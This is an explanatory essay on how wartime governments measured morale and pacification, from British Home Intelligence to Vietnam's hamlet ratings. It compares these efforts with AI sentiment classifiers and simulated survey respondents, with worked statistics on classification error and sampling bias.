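# Measuring a population's will: what past morale and pacification metrics teach about AI indicators

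## What morale, pacification and collective will mean, and how they are measured

Morale is a group's willingness and capacity to keep supporting an effort, most often a war. Governments have long wanted to know the state of morale among their own people and the enemy's. From the Second World War on they tried to measure it, first with interviewers and observers in pubs, and later with questionnaires processed by computer. Machine-learning systems now produce similar figures. Some classify social-media posts by the opinions they express, some have a language model answer a survey in place of a person, and some estimate the probability of a revolt or a surrender. An *AI indicator of collective will* is any such figure offered as a measure of what a population wants or will do.

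### Four concepts that come apart

The historian Paul Addison called morale "the woolliest concept of the war", and Mackay (2002), in *Half the Battle*, a history of civilian morale in Britain, shows its meaning shifting as the war went on. The Home Intelligence Division, which monitored the public mood for the Ministry of Information, never wrote down a definition of morale. For two years it tracked rumours, complaints and grumbling. Six months into the war, Mass-Observation, an independent research organisation that did the same work on commission, proposed defining morale as the interest people took in the war and how worthwhile they felt it to be. A year later, reporting on Glasgow under bombing, it added hard work, high production and a readiness for sacrifice. By October 1941 the director of Home Intelligence was also arguing, in a memorandum, for judging morale by what people did.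 Mackay attributes the change to experience, since the observers had only first principles to go on in 1939 but had seen air raids by 1941.

Mackay's working definition of morale includes both feelings (apathy, defeatism, cheerfulness, belief in victory) and behaviour (absenteeism, strikes, volunteering, high output). The two can point in opposite directions, and wartime Germany is the clearest case. The American Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to study the effects of Allied air attack. Its report *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) examined how bombing changed the "willingness and capacity" of civilians to support the German war effort. The Survey found fear, hopelessness and apathy in the bombed towns, but only "somewhat diminished industrial productivity". It attributed this partly to terror, since the Gestapo arrested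 roughly one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence in 1944, and partly to habit, since it thought German workers were obedient and industrious by tradition. The arrests are stronger evidence than the appeal to national character, which is less convincing today. Whether German morale counts as low or high depends on whether one measures people's mood or their work.

*Will to fight* is a narrower idea: the disposition of soldiers, a government or a population to go on resisting when they could stop. Armed forces build doctrine on it without defining it clearly. Ben Connable, a retired Marine officer, notes in his introduction to a special issue of Marine Corps University Press' *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2026) that the American joint force had no official definition as of early 2026. He offers a working definition that research teams drew from more than 200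 publications: "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere as needed". *National Will to Fight*, a RAND study by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, locates a nation's will in its government's decision to continue or end a conflict, which is quite different from the public's mood. NATO doctrine, however, defines will partly by morale, as *Preventing an Unacknowledged Assumption* (McIntyre, 2026) points out. The German evidence is a reason to keep the two separate. On some of the Bombing Survey's measures, the morale of committed Nazis fell at least as far as other people's. Bombing plainly frightened them, but it did not necessarily make them willing to give up.

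*Pacification*, in the Vietnam War, was the effort to bring the rural population under the South Vietnamese government's protection and win its support. *PSYOP Support of Pacification*, a policy paper for the American mission's propaganda staff, cites an official definition of it as a military, political, economic and social process of building local government that answers to the people and involves them. The paper calls the objective "essentially psychological". Yet Prados, in *The Conundrum of Pacification*, finds that no definition had general acceptance during the war, and that the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms still had no entry for the word in September 1974. These accounts are compatible, because the agencies doing the work each had their own idea of the job despite the official definition. Some thought it was mainly about security, which an outsider can at least partly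 observe, while others thought it was about loyalty, which an outsider mostly can't observe.

That difference mattered in 1971, when official figures put 92.4 per cent of South Vietnamese in secure or reasonably secure places and 1.1 per cent under the control of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Tho (1980), a South Vietnamese general who helped to plan the programme, writes in *Pacification* that communist forces were avoiding battle while they prepared the offensive of 1972. Prados thinks it impossible to say how much of the quiet was real improvement and how much was guerrillas waiting for the Americans to leave. He also reports that large numbers of insurgent agents and supporters surfaced from the population in Saigon's last days. Tho thinks that pacification had not failed, and that South Vietnam fell in 1975 because its weakened army could not hold off the North's. The two men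 disagree about how much loyalty the government had won, but by either account a quiet hamlet could hold people who were hostile to the government.

*Collective will* is what a population as a whole wants or will act for. It may differ from the average of private opinions, because people seldom take a risk together unless each expects others to join. The Bombing Survey estimated that by the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans regarded the war as lost, but widespread behaviour that endangered the war effort came only in the closing months, when the front was also collapsing. Thinking a war is lost is different from wanting to end it, however, and the interviews took place after the surrender, so hindsight may have affected the answers. Fear makes people less likely to act on their opinions. It also makes evidence about those opinions less reliable, because it can lead to *preference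 falsification*, which means publicly stating a view other than one's private one under social or official pressure.

### From a population to a number

Every indicator of this kind involves the same steps, whatever the technology. A ministry might want to know, for example, how good morale is in its factory towns.

1. **Define the thing.** The ministry decides that morale means workers' willingness and capacity to keep up war production.
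2. **Collect signs of it.** Clerks ask each factory how many shifts its workers missed.
3. **Score the signs.** An analyst turns each factory's absence rate into a grade from 1 to 5.
4. **Add the scores up.** The analyst averages the factories into a figure for the town, and has to choose whether a large factory counts for more than a small one.
5. **Report the result.** A single number goes up to the minister, usually without the clerks' doubts attached.
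6. **Act on it.** The minister sends more food, or more police. If the town belongs to the enemy, the minister may send bombers.

The first four steps follow social scientists' general description of measurement, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply to the testing of AI systems in *Position*. They distinguish the loose idea people start from, the explicit definition they narrow it to, the instruments that put the definition into practice, and the resulting measurements. They complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the loose idea to an instrument, so that nobody can say exactly what the instrument measures. Home Intelligence did the same in 1939.

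The missed shifts are a *proxy*, something countable that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Any measure of will or morale has to be a proxy, but some proxies are very poor. Tho remarks that dropping a million propaganda leaflets did not guarantee that anyone had been won over.

*Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to measure. Missed shifts lose validity as a measure of morale after an air raid, when determined workers cannot reach the factory because the trams have stopped. They also lose validity in a police state, where they overstate morale because people who have given up hope still clock in. Wallach and colleagues add that validity in one setting does not carry over to another, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

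*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Two clerks can agree on a count of absences that is still a poor guide to morale, and AI models can likewise agree on wrong answers. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), sixteen language models predicted the results of real surveys. Measured by squared distance, the predictions of the two strongest models were almost three times closer to each other than to the true answers. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so checking one against the other would have given an analyst false reassurance.

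*Coverage bias* is error that occurs because some people are more likely than others to appear in the data. In the factory example, the ministry has no data on people without factory jobs. The usual protection is a *probability survey*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being asked.

*Campbell's law*, a rule of thumb from research on social programmes, holds that the more people use a figure to make decisions, the more the people judged by it will distort it. An early example comes from Vietnam's strategic hamlets, fortified settlements meant to separate villagers from the guerrillas. In 1963, Tho recalls, official statistics put more than ten million people in some 9,000 such hamlets and in the towns, which implied that the government controlled about 70 per cent of the country. A quick check in 1964 found that only a tenth of the hamlets were defensible. The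 statistics rested on reports from province chiefs, who were in effect assessing their own performance.

### The cases, old and new

The historical cases run from 1939 to 1975. British officials and Mass-Observation reported on home morale from the start of the Second World War. In June and July 1945, the Bombing Survey's staff interviewed 3,711 German civilians. The Survey used the interviews to create its Morale Index and published its findings in May 1947. In Vietnam, American commands kept the notorious body counts of enemy dead. After a visit in October 1966, the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for a better measure of who controlled which areas than local officials' opinions. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly rating of the countryside. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) dates the system to 1967 and describes it as highly controversial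 even then.

AI indicators come in three kinds. Text classifiers label what people write online. A sentiment classifier records whether the tone is positive or negative, while *stance classification* records the position a text takes on a named question. The choice of label matters because a furious post about shortages at the front may come from someone who wants the war fought harder. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that answers a survey question as a person of a given description would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with launching this idea of a "silicon sample", using American political surveys. It also relays the main warning against the idea, that a plausible answer is easily mistaken for a valid one. Forecasting systems estimate the probability of an event, such as a government falling within three months, instead of measuring attitudes.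 Their great advantage is that anyone can check them afterwards, because the event either happens or does not.

Bang and colleagues rate a survey simulator as worth a certain number of respondents when its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a random sample of that size. Most of their models estimated the percentages for a whole population directly, and simulating a panel of sixteen individuals was not consistently more accurate. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, which the models could not have seen in training, they were worth between 7 and 49 people. On a question that splits a population 60 to 40, a sample of 49 typically misses by about 7 percentage points and a sample of 7 by about 18. That accuracy saves money for a pollster with a small budget, but those polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe. On older surveys the best model was worth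 23 respondents overall and only 13 to 17 in three collections that cover people with less of a presence online, including the African and Latin American ones. The simulators therefore have a coverage bias, as surveys do, and the populations that armies most want to measure are often those with less of a presence online.

Faults in such figures matter because the figures can influence how wars are fought and reported. The Bombing Survey found that morale fell most between unbombed and lightly bombed towns, and concluded that lighter raids on as many places as possible would have damaged it more than heavy raids on a few. It thought that such research during the war could have made the effect on German morale greater, "perhaps even crucial", but Allied commanders had not collected the data, so the advice came only afterward. In Vietnam, the figures were used to show progress. History News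 Network's *Judging What's Vital*, an essay on measuring progress in Vietnam and Afghanistan, disputes the common belief that the army relied on body counts alone. It describes a command that gathered statistics on almost everything, including 90,000 pages a month from the hamlet ratings. According to the essay, most officers knew that will and morale were hard to measure, and under pressure to show progress they reported what they could count.

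More recently, the question has been how long an army or a government would hold out. McIntyre cites a 2022 Senate hearing at which Senator Angus King said that within a year the United States had overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight and underestimated Ukraine's. These errors were obvious without an index, and they make the demand for better judgements understandable. Connable lists new assessment tools for military and intelligence staff, though he doubts that any reliable general model of human will can exist.

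Some faults of the old metrics seem to come from the instruments of the time, and others from the task itself. Tho complains of the delay between gathering information in a hamlet and issuing the final report, and of district chiefs who could not make enough spot checks. Faster machines and more sources of data might have helped with both. But someone who hides an opinion from the police has every reason to keep it off social media too. AI may also bring faults that the old methods did not have. A ministry in 1941 could send out a second observer who had a different upbringing and visited different pubs, whereas Bang and colleagues found that sixteen language models make most of their mistakes in common.

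## Listening to what people say: wartime morale reports and social-media sentiment

Britain's Ministry of Information began the Second World War with no means of finding out what the public thought. In December 1939 it appointed Mary Adams, a television producer, to build a Home Intelligence department. She wanted the department to assess morale and to tell officials what people were thinking and doing, so that they could plan publicity and test its effect. Adams planned a monthly report, but after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940, officials wanted one every day. Her small staff produced one every day except Sunday from 18 May to 27 September, then switched to weekly reports.

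Between noon and 2.30 the Ministry's regional officers telephoned their impressions of local morale, drawn from colleagues, conversations they overheard or started on the way to work, and hurried visits to pubs. In London the staff rang about twenty people a day from a network that included doctors, publicans, clergy and shop stewards. They had begun with people they knew, who then suggested others. Adams wrote the overview, and the report was ready at 4.45. About a hundred copies went out, a quarter of them to other ministries.

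Adams also had material that people had not volunteered. Postal censors analysed private letters for her, the police Special Branch passed on its reports, and Mass-Observation's observers eavesdropped. To check these impressions she agreed, somewhat reluctantly, to a Wartime Social Survey, whose interviewers asked people a standard set of questions face to face. When newspapers discovered the Survey in July 1940, they called its interviewers "Cooper's Snoopers", after the minister, Duff Cooper. The press missed the eavesdropping, which was more intrusive. People had some reason to be careful what they said that summer, because the authorities had prosecuted a number of them for "defeatist" remarks.

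The reports were uneven. The one for 31 May 1940 recorded, with little evidence, that the town of Horsham "continues 'smug'". Two years later the compilers were more careful. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report No. 87* (1942) lists 32 kinds of source, from thirteen regional offices to police duty rooms and BBC listener research, and cites them by number at the end of each section. Where they could, the compilers also gave the number of regions that had reported a feeling. After the great air raid on Cologne, for instance, eight regions mentioned that British losses did not seem too heavy, and two mentioned a small minority who doubted the value of such large raids. This was a crude measure of opinion, because each region counted once however many people there held the view, and Northern Ireland counted for as much as London.

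The compilers warned readers at the front that the public is readier to criticise than to praise, so an accurate picture would look gloomy, and that if a subject did not appear, few people were complaining about it. They also wrote that there were "no absolutes" in public feeling, so a single report meant little and readers should look only at changes over the series. People who build sentiment indices today often defend them in the same way, and that defence depends on an assumption that the arithmetic below shows.

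### Informers in Germany

The German equivalent came from the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the intelligence service of the SS. From late 1939 its domestic department, under Otto Ohlendorf, issued the *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich"), usually two or three times a week. The reports drew on informers, whom historians generally number at about 30,000. Most were unpaid and worked as teachers, doctors, lawyers or officials. They secretly noted what colleagues, customers and fellow passengers said. Local SD offices collected the notes, regional offices condensed them, and editors in Berlin merged the regional summaries into a national report. It opened with the general mood, then covered subjects such as culture, law and the economy.

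Ohlendorf justified the service by arguing that a state with no free press needed some other way to hear criticism. Its method resembled Adams's, which also relied on well-placed acquaintances and overheard talk. But in Germany, people who feared the Gestapo were careful what they said in front of strangers, which would make discontent look smaller than it was. Informers who wanted to seem useful had a motive to find more discontent. Nobody can now say how far these two errors offset each other, and each round of condensing moved the reports further from what people had actually said. Historians still value the reports because they contain so much that the regime did not want to hear. Nazi leaders eventually curbed them for that reason.

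### The memorandum of October 1941

By the autumn of 1941, Home Intelligence had produced a year of weekly reports. Its director, the physician Stephen Taylor, reviewed them in *Home Morale and Public Opinion*, a Ministry of Information memorandum dated 1 October that Mackay attributes to him. Taylor defined morale as a state of "conduct and behaviour", so for him what people said was at best a clue to it.

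Taylor distinguished public opinion from morale. He did not think of public opinion as a simple sum of private opinions, because opposite opinions do not cancel out. If half of a town wants peace talks and the other half wants to fight on, subtracting one half from the other gives zero, the same score as a town where nobody has a view. The two towns would behave very differently under strain. Many sentiment indices subtract the share of negative posts from the share of positive ones, and so hide the division that Taylor wanted his readers to notice.

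Taylor found that grumbling was often loudest when the war was going well and fell silent when it was going badly. He thought that a born pessimist often made the most reliable soldier. If the Ministry had built a morale index from complaints, it would have shown morale falling in good weeks and recovering in bad ones. Taylor was describing the British and gave no reason to expect the same of other populations. But before treating complaints as a sign of low morale, an analyst would have to find out whether they rise or fall with morale in the population being studied.

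Taylor criticised talk as a measure of morale but mostly relied on it himself. He named four signs of good morale: the public had readily accepted compulsory fire-watching, had asked for a higher income tax, was asking the government to conscript women, and was complaining that factories were not yet working "all out". The last three are things people said, and the first is conduct that the law required. He closed by writing that he saw no evidence that anything short of extermination could defeat the British people, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a year of overheard conversation.

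### From posts to an index

A text-sentiment system replaces the telephone calls and pub visits with software. Gupta, Kumar and Ojjela, of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, favour wider military use of such systems. Their paper, *Sentiment Analysis for Defence Ecosystem and Armed Forces*, divides the job into gathering, processing and analysing data. A finer division makes it easier to see where errors arise. Suppose a ministry wants to know what share of Ukrainians would give up territory for peace.

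**Collection.** The analyst picks a platform, a period and some search terms. A search for "negotiations" finds everyone who mentions negotiations, including the people who are furious about them, and misses anyone who expresses the same view in other words. The analyst also has to decide who counts as Ukrainian. Most posts carry no location, so the author's language or profile has to stand in for it. Taylor noticed that long-standing troubles dropped out of the newspapers while people went on minding them, and a stream of posts probably has the same gap. (Who posts at all, and which accounts are fake, is a larger problem that needs its own treatment.)

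Ukrainians write in Ukrainian, Russian and surzhyk, a mixture of the two. An analyst can translate everything into English, which loses slang and irony, or use a multilingual model, which may make more mistakes in one language than in another. With a multilingual model, the sentiment index can move simply because people switch languages, as many Ukrainians did after the invasion.

The simplest tools for classifying text look words up in a list. VADER, a free program designed for social media, adds points for words like "excellent" and subtracts them for words like "failure", with rules for slang and emojis. Later systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and those built on transformer models such as BERT take account of the words around each word. Analysts now also give general-purpose language models written instructions for labelling text. Both the trained systems and the general-purpose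 models can label either tone or stance, and the ministry's question is about stance.

Stance classification needs a question as exact as a pollster's. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked such a question since May 2022, and the documentation for its *Readiness of the Ukrainian Population for Territorial Concessions* gives the wording. Respondents choose between two statements, which interviewers read in random order: that Ukraine may give up some territory to reach peace quickly and keep its independence, or that it should not do so under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and independence comes under threat. Very few social-media posts answer a question like this, so an accurate classifier will label most posts "unclear".

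**Weighting.** Counting every post equally gives a person who posts fifty times a day more weight than forty-nine people who post once. Counting each author once avoids this, but the analyst must then decide how to count someone who has changed their mind. Pollsters adjust their samples to match the population, but an analyst of posts seldom knows the age, sex or region of the people posting, which pollsters use to make that adjustment.

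**Index.** Finally, the analyst divides one count by another, and the choice of denominator can matter more than all the earlier steps. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Hakimov and Cheema of 1.5 million tweets about the war in 60 languages. It classed 89 per cent as unsure, 7.3 per cent as pro-Ukraine and 2.7 per cent as pro-Russia. Support for Ukraine is 7.3 per cent of all tweets, or 73 per cent of the tweets that took a side. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

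### What labelling errors do to the figure

Gupta and colleagues tested these tools in a small experiment, using tweets about Agnipath, an Indian military recruitment scheme that had set off protests. They labelled 35 per cent of the tweets positive, 35 per cent negative and 30 per cent neutral by hand. The corresponding shares were 45, 35 and 20 per cent for VADER, 40, 40 and 20 for a transformer model, and 45, 40 and 15 for a hybrid of the two. The researchers called the hybrid's result the most refined, although its shares were the furthest from the hand-labelled ones.

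The hybrid was the least accurate when checked against the researchers' own hand count. It was off by 30 points in total across the three classes, while VADER and the transformer were each off by 20. Both tools had missed a third of the neutral tweets, and combining them increased that error. The researchers concluded that public sentiment towards the scheme was "certainly favourable", though their hand count was evenly split. They had also chosen the tweets to represent a range of views, so no count of them, by hand or by machine, could measure how the public was divided.

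Simple algebra gives the effect of such errors on an index. Let *p* be the true share of posts that express a view. Let *s* be the rate at which the classifier catches posts that do express it, and *t* the rate at which it correctly passes over posts that do not. Then

observed share = *s*·*p* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

The first term is the real cases that the classifier caught, and the second is the false alarms.

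A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time in both directions has *s* = *t* = 0.8. If the true share is 20 per cent, the index is 0.16 + 0.16, or 32 per cent. If the true share doubles to 40 per cent, the index is 0.32 + 0.12, or 44 per cent. The index rises by only twelve points when the true share rises by twenty, but it moves in the right direction, and an analyst can still compare one week with the next as long as *s* and *t* stay fixed.

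If the true share stays at 20 per cent while *t* falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the index becomes 0.16 + 0.24, or 40 per cent, a rise of eight points although nobody has changed their mind. Ordinary events could cause this, such as a new sarcastic catchphrase that the classifier scores by its literal meaning, or a week of debate about a peace plan in which opponents use the same words as supporters.

This is the weak point in Home Intelligence's advice to look only at changes. The advice is sound if the error rates stay constant, but Taylor's own finding about grumbling implies that they did not. An index that counts grumbling as a sign of low morale misclassifies determined people who grumble. When the war goes well, determined people grumble more, so *t* falls and the index shows morale getting worse.

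False alarms distort the results most when a view is rare. In February 2023 about 9 per cent of KIIS respondents were ready to give up territory. If 9 per cent of posts expressed that view, the 80 per cent classifier would label 25 per cent of posts as expressing it. About seven in ten of those labels would be wrong, so a government looking for a small group of dissenters this way would mostly find people who don't hold the view.

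### Correcting the figure

An analyst who knows *s* and *t* can turn the formula round:

*p* = (observed share + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

With an observed share of 32 per cent and *s* = *t* = 0.8, this gives 0.12 / 0.6, the true share of 20 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction becomes unreliable as *s* + *t* approaches 1. The classifier is then little better than chance and the denominator shrinks towards zero, so small errors in the observed share become large errors in the estimate. If *s* and *t* are both 0.55, every error in the observed share is multiplied by ten. The correction also needs current values of *s* and *t*. In the example where *t* slipped to 0.7, an analyst who still believed it was 0.8 would "correct" the reading of 40 per cent to 33 per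 cent and report a rise of thirteen points, which is worse than the eight-point rise in the raw index.

Newer methods avoid this problem by not using error rates. People label a fresh random sample of the posts that the machine has labelled, and the analyst uses the gap between the two sets of labels to correct the total. Statisticians call one family of these methods prediction-powered inference. Suppose the machine finds the view in 40 per cent of 100,000 posts. In a random sample of 500 of those posts, the machine finds it in 40 per cent and human readers find it in 20 per cent. The analyst subtracts the twenty-point gap and reports 20 per cent. The correction does not depend on why the machine was wrong or whether its errors are new this week.

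The method shows how little a poor classifier adds. In this example, with *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.7, the 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Simply subtracting the gap gives 4.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the machine. A refined version relies on the machine's labels only as far as they track the human ones. It brings the margin down to 3.2 points, about what 600 human labels would give, so reading 100,000 posts by machine has added the equivalent of about 100 human labels. With a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time in both directions, the same 500 labels would give as small a margin as more than 1,800 human labels alone.

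This correction seems to fix one fault of the old reports. Adams could not have said how often her regional officers mistook a grumbler for a defeatist. An analyst today can measure that kind of error each week by having a few hundred posts read carefully, provided that the readers know the language and agree with one another. However, the correction estimates only the share of posts that express a view, not the share of people who hold it.

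### Did posts show Ukrainians turning from talks to victory?

One claim about the war in Ukraine seems to show text analysis detecting a major change in public opinion. Gupta (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis for Indian Defence Ecosystem and Armed Forces*, reports that analysis of Twitter (now X) posts in March 2022 found over half of Ukrainians in favour of immediate negotiations, even if that meant giving up territory. By March 2023, he writes, 73 per cent wanted to fight until victory. His joint paper with Kumar and Ojjela makes the same claim without the figures, and both papers describe the shift as making strategists think again.

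Gupta gives no sample, search terms, classifier or error rates for the two figures. The joint paper cites two works for the change in sentiment, and judging by their titles, both are datasets of tweets. One dates from 2022, so it cannot contain anything from March 2023. Gupta's paper and the joint paper also contradict themselves later. They describe resistance as the main sentiment throughout, with support for negotiation growing as the war went on, but then report that think tanks traced a shift from fighting until victory to diplomacy and back to resistance.

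Pollsters asked Ukrainians about the same subject at the time. Rating Group's *Fourth National Survey of Ukrainians in War (March 12-13, 2022)* (2022) and Info Sapiens' *The share of Ukrainians who oppose the recognition of the occupied territories* (2022) cover the first weeks of the war. Euromaidan Press (2023) reported the KIIS results for May 2022 and February 2023. Gallup asked each year whether Ukraine should fight until it won or negotiate an end as soon as possible, and its *Half of Ukrainians Want Quick, Negotiated End to War* (2024) compares the first three years.

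| When | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 March 2022 | Rating Group | 64% saw compromise, in talks involving other countries, as the real way to end the war; 1% would accept most Russian demands |
| 14–15 March 2022 | Info Sapiens | 84% opposed recognising Crimea as Russian to end the war |
| May 2022 | KIIS, in Euromaidan Press | 82% against giving up any territory |
| 2022 (September) | Gallup | 73% for fighting until victory |
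| February 2023 | KIIS, in Euromaidan Press | 87% against giving up any territory |
| 2023 (July and August) | Gallup | 63% for fighting until victory, 27% for negotiating |
| August and October 2024 | Gallup | 38% for fighting until victory, 52% for negotiating |

Half of the claim about March 2022 has some support, since a majority in the Rating Group's survey favoured a negotiated compromise. The part about territory does not, because most people who wanted talks did not want to give up land. In the same survey, 86 per cent wanted Ukraine to use every opportunity to recover the occupied parts of Donbas, and 80 per cent wanted the same for Crimea. At the end of the month, Info Sapiens (2022) still found at least 80 per cent opposed to recognising Russia's hold on either. Euromaidan Press' *More Ukrainians support military alliance with UK & Poland than NATO accession* (2022) adds that,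 in a Rating poll of 18 March, Ukrainians overwhelmingly rejected a truce before Russian troops had left.

The supposed turn towards victory is harder to judge, because no series has a reading in both months. The KIIS figure rose five points, but from an already very high level and starting two months too late to test the claim. Gallup's fell from 73 per cent to 63. Gallup's *Ukrainians Stand Behind War Effort Despite Some Fatigue* (2023) first reported the two readings as 70 and 60, also a ten-point fall. By July 2025 the figure had fallen to 24 per cent, according to Gallup's *Ukrainian Support for War Effort Collapses* (2025). None of these polls found a majority for conceding territory in 2022.

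Gupta's two numbers look much like Gallup's in reverse order. Gallup found 73 per cent for victory in 2022 and, in 2024, 52 per cent for negotiation, about half of whom were open to ceding some land. That may be a coincidence, and a different poll fits the date better. Oleksiy Antypovych, head of the Rating Group, told LB.ua (2025) that around the start of 2023, 73 per cent of Ukrainians saw the return of Crimea and Donbas as the outcome they wanted. If either poll is the origin, the figure came from a survey rather than from social-media posts.

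These results may also have come from running a classifier on posts. *Victory Despite the Cost* (Matsiyevsky 2023) reports that 8 to 10 per cent of KIIS respondents were ready for territorial concessions between May 2022 and May 2023. If the people posting resembled those respondents and the true share was 10 per cent, a classifier that caught 80 per cent of real cases would have to mislabel 47 per cent of all the other posts to produce an index of 50. It could do so by counting every favourable mention of negotiations as willingness to give up land, since most people in the March survey spoke favourably of negotiations.

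The polls have weaknesses. KIIS and Info Sapiens did not reach Ukrainians who had fled abroad or people in areas that Russia or its proxies held before the invasion. Gallup later left out places where Ukrainian mobile networks no longer worked, home to 10 to 12 per cent of the population. Answers also depend on wording, which is why 64 per cent could favour compromise in one survey while more than 80 per cent refused to recognise the loss of land in another. Matsiyevsky advises caution with all wartime surveys, though he finds that face-to-face and telephone surveys broadly agree. The pollsters published their questions, dates and samples, so readers can challenge the results. Gupta gives no comparable details for his figures, and he is urging officers among his readers to use the method.

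### Armies that use it and armies that might

Gupta says that American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan tracked local feeling towards coalition forces, that the Israeli military has used IBM's Watson to analyse media and public communication, and that the British Ministry of Defence has used a Microsoft tool to follow sentiment during crises. He gives no source beside any of these claims, though some may well be true. His best-known example changes between the summary and the body of the article. In the summary, Israeli forces analysed over 400,000 conversations on the forum site Reddit during the war with Hamas. In the body, a dataset of nearly 400,000 Reddit conversations "allowed" Israeli forces to counter misinformation. Academic researchers created the dataset, called IsamasRed, and its existence is not evidence that an army used it. For China, he does cite a source, the Pentagon's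 2022 report on Chinese military power, but only to say that the People's Liberation Army is developing such tools.

Firmer evidence is scarce, partly because of secrecy. StrategyPage's *Social Media In The Combat Zone* (2018) reported that intelligence agencies and companies had been building social-media analysis tools for more than a decade, that the military restricted their use, and that the results were usually classified. It also reported that the US Army wanted a tool that would summarise local social media in English for troops in combat zones, in close to real time.

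Other documents are plainly proposals. *#WarLeveragingSocialMedia*, a student paper at the US Naval War College, recommends using social media in intelligence work and operational planning. *Leveraging Social Media Intelligence and Open-Source Intelligence for AI-Driven Predictive Analytics* (Troublefield and Lovera, 2026) is an occasional paper for the American Joint Special Operations University, published in April. It discusses how social-media intelligence could feed AI systems that make predictions to support special operations, psychological operations and counterinsurgency. The paper covers methods and frameworks and is not a record of a system in service. The difficulties it discusses include adversaries manipulating the data and the question of whether the information is authentic.

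## Who is missing from the data and who is faked

Checking a classifier's labels doesn't correct for the people who never posted, and collecting more posts barely helps. It can be shown with simple algebra that an analyst with data on three million accounts may know less about a country than a pollster who has interviewed a thousand people.

### Sample size and sample quality

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng studied the error of an average, meaning the gap between the average in the data and the average in the whole population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that it always equals a product of three terms:

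error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

The share of the population that appears in the data is *f*. The standard deviation of the view, *σ*, measures how divided people are, and for a yes-or-no question it is largest when they split evenly. The correlation between appearing in the data and holding the view is *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero when people who hold the view are as likely to appear as everyone else, and negative when they are less likely.

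To prove this, let each person have one number that is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if not, and another that is 1 if they hold the view and 0 if not. The error equals the covariance of the two numbers divided by *f*. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of the first number is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the middle term.

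Suppose a country has 30 million adults, and 12 million of them, or 40 per cent, want peace talks. Some are afraid to say so, and only 7 per cent of the 12 million post about the war, against 12 per cent of other adults. The analyst collects 0.84 million authors who want talks and 2.16 million who do not, labels them all correctly, and reports 28 per cent. One adult in ten is in the data, so the middle term is √9, or 3. The standard deviation is 0.49 and the correlation is −0.08. The product of the three terms is −0.12, so the reported figure is 12 points too low.

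A correlation of 0.08, which many researchers would dismiss as negligible, makes an estimate from three million authors only as accurate as one from a random sample of 17 people, which typically misses by the same twelve points. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes random sampling and would give 0.05 of a point either side of 28 per cent. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

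Random sampling works because the pollster's choice of people has nothing to do with their views. In a country of 30 million, it keeps the correlation between being sampled and holding a given view at around 0.0002. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for non-random samples, describes this correlation, which measures data quality, as the only one of the three terms in a survey's error that an analyst controls.

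Very small differences in response rates are enough to distort a survey. From a survey on the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a preference and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. If half of all voters supported Trump, response rates of 0.95 per cent among his supporters and 1.05 per cent among everyone else would produce this correlation.

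The identity is exact only if people's recorded answers are true. People who post but misstate their views out of fear add another error.

### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Analysts can seldom test this on opinions because nobody knows the true figure, but governments do count vaccine doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose.

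| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The smallest survey did best, and its margin of error included the official figure in ten of eleven waves. In April the Facebook survey's error was about what you would expect from a random sample of fewer than ten people. On an evenly split question, a random sample of nine people typically misses by about 17 points.

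Facebook invited its own users, while Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets to members without internet access. The Facebook survey also gave too little weight to people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine. Weighting explains only part of the gap, though, and how a pollster recruits people matters at least as much. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Ipsos data using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did, the Ipsos estimate of uptake was 2 points too high, while the Facebook estimate was 11 points too high.

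In India, too, a larger survey was less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a Facebook-based survey of about 25,000 people with a conventional one of about 2,700. The larger survey's error averaged 37 per cent and the smaller one's 14 per cent.

The Facebook survey's designers objected to an early version of the American study. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied that they had built the survey to spot changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays steady. They pointed out that Meng's identity concerns only the average for a whole population. To rank the states by vaccination rate on 27 March as well as their survey did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people, and by the summer 15,000 to 20,000.

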